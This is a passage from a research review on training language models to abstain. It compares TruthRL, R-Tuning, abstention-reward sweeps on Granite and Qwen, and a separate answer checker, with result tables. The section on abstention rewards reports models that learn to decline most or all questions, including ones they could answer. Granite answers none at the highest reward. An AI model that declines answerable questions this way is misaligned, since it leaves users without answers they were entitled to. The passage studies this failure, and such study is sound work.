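| Correctness only | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The two trained copies differed only in their reward. The copy whose reward treated abstentions as errors stopped abstaining, while the copy whose reward treated them as neutral abstained often. This is close to a direct test of Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing, which had lacked one.

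When given documents, TruthRL gave 7.8 fewer correct answers per hundred questions than the copy trained only for correctness, but also 28.9 fewer wrong ones. This is better overall unless giving a correct answer matters nearly four times as much as avoiding a wrong one. TruthRL did less well on the hardest set, whose questions require several linked facts. Without documents, it answered 8.2% of these questions correctly and 16.0% wrongly, so it would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

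Developers can also teach abstention through examples. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes R-Tuning, in which each training answer ends with "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether the model got the question right before this training. On Llama without documents, a version that used "I don't know" got 19.9% of answers right and 33.5% wrong, which was worse than TruthRL.

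#### When a model stops answering

The reward for abstaining is difficult to set. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied it for two small models, Granite and Qwen, on four-option medical exam questions. A correct answer always earned 1 point and a wrong one −1. If abstaining earns r and the model has probability p of being correct, answering has an expected reward of p − (1 − p), which is greater than r when p is above (1 + r)/2. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite answered 47% of the questions correctly and Qwen 68%.

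| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen3-4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Neither model abstained when the reward for abstaining was −0.5, since even a random guess among four options breaks even at that level. Granite stopped answering most questions once the break-even point rose above its overall accuracy, and at a reward of 0.3 it answered none. Qwen's accuracy stayed above the break-even point throughout. At the highest reward, Qwen gave about 20 fewer correct answers and 22 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than before training. That is a poor trade for everyday questions but perhaps a reasonable one in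 medicine. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, offer an explanation for why a model rewarded for abstaining can end up abstaining too often. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of r, a wrong answer earns nothing, and an abstention earns b. If the model has a probability p of answering correctly, abstaining has the higher expected reward when b is greater than p × r. Ideally, the model would apply this rule to each question separately, but training on one question also changes its answers to others. If abstaining earns more on average, the model can drift toward abstaining in general, including on questions it could have answered.

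They tested the rule in seven settings, including logic puzzles, finding bugs in programs and abstaining on school mathematics. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. Adding one point to each of Jha and colleagues' rewards puts them in the same form. The rule then correctly predicts that Granite collapses at the two highest settings and Qwen at none. The match is rough because standard GRPO also rescales the rewards, which moves the threshold.

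Accuracy rises during training, so the timing of changes to the reward matters. On the harder logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov first gave a high reward for answers that a checker could verify, then lowered it once the model had improved. The model still gave the verdict that required proof in at least 67% of cases. When they used the lower reward from the start, the share fell to between 4% and 15%, and was at most 47% after 160 training steps. For abstention, the equivalent would be raising the reward for "I don't know" only after accuracy has improved, but they did not test this.

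Some models have the opposite problem and never abstain. GRPO can reward only what the model writes, and Granite almost never wrote "I don't know" on open-ended mathematics questions. Reinforcement learning alone raised its accuracy from 46% to 66%, but it still abstained on none of them. Jha and colleagues then first trained it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a lower reward for abstaining, the model got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, this produced 31 fewer correct answers and 8 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions.

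None of these researchers measured how users react to an assistant that declines a third or more of their questions. In the Copilot trial, expressing doubt alone made people less keen to use the system, so frequent abstention could well lower ratings further. None of the researchers tested whether a model that had abstained would answer if the user insisted.

### Training a separate model to check answers

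A developer can train a second component to decide which of a model's answers to show, without changing the model itself. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared this approach with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. They had the model answer 2,000 trivia questions four times each, graded the answers, and trained a copy of the model to estimate, from the question and answer alone, the probability that the answer was correct. The system shows an answer only if that probability is above a threshold, which was 65% or 85% in these tests.

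The table gives averages over the two thresholds. The filter in the second row uses P(True), the untrained model's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct, adjusted to match its accuracy.

| System | Trivia questions answered | Wrong, of those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Filter using the original model's P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% |
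| Reinforcement learning, four versions | 28–46% | 22–31% |
| Trained checker | 30.9% | 14.5% |

The checker answered more questions than the simple filter and made fewer mistakes, but it still answered only about 30 of every hundred questions, 26 correctly and 4 incorrectly. The original model gave about 45 correct answers and 34 wrong ones. The grading program rejected some valid answers, so the true error rates are probably lower, though correcting the grading errors found in a sample of 150 replies barely changed the checker's advantage.

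All four versions of reinforcement learning made the model more selective. The researchers could not tell which version was best because their ranking changed between training runs. One likely difficulty is the same lack of variety that affected Granite. If every reply in a group is an attempt to answer, a higher penalty lowers all the scores equally, and the model learns nothing about when to abstain.

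The checker did much worse on another dataset, Natural Questions. It answered 9.5% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong, although the thresholds required error rates below 35% and 15%. It would have scored higher by abstaining from every question. Terven and colleagues had set the checker's probabilities using only trivia questions. A developer whose users ask about many subjects would need to test and adjust those probabilities on each kind of question.
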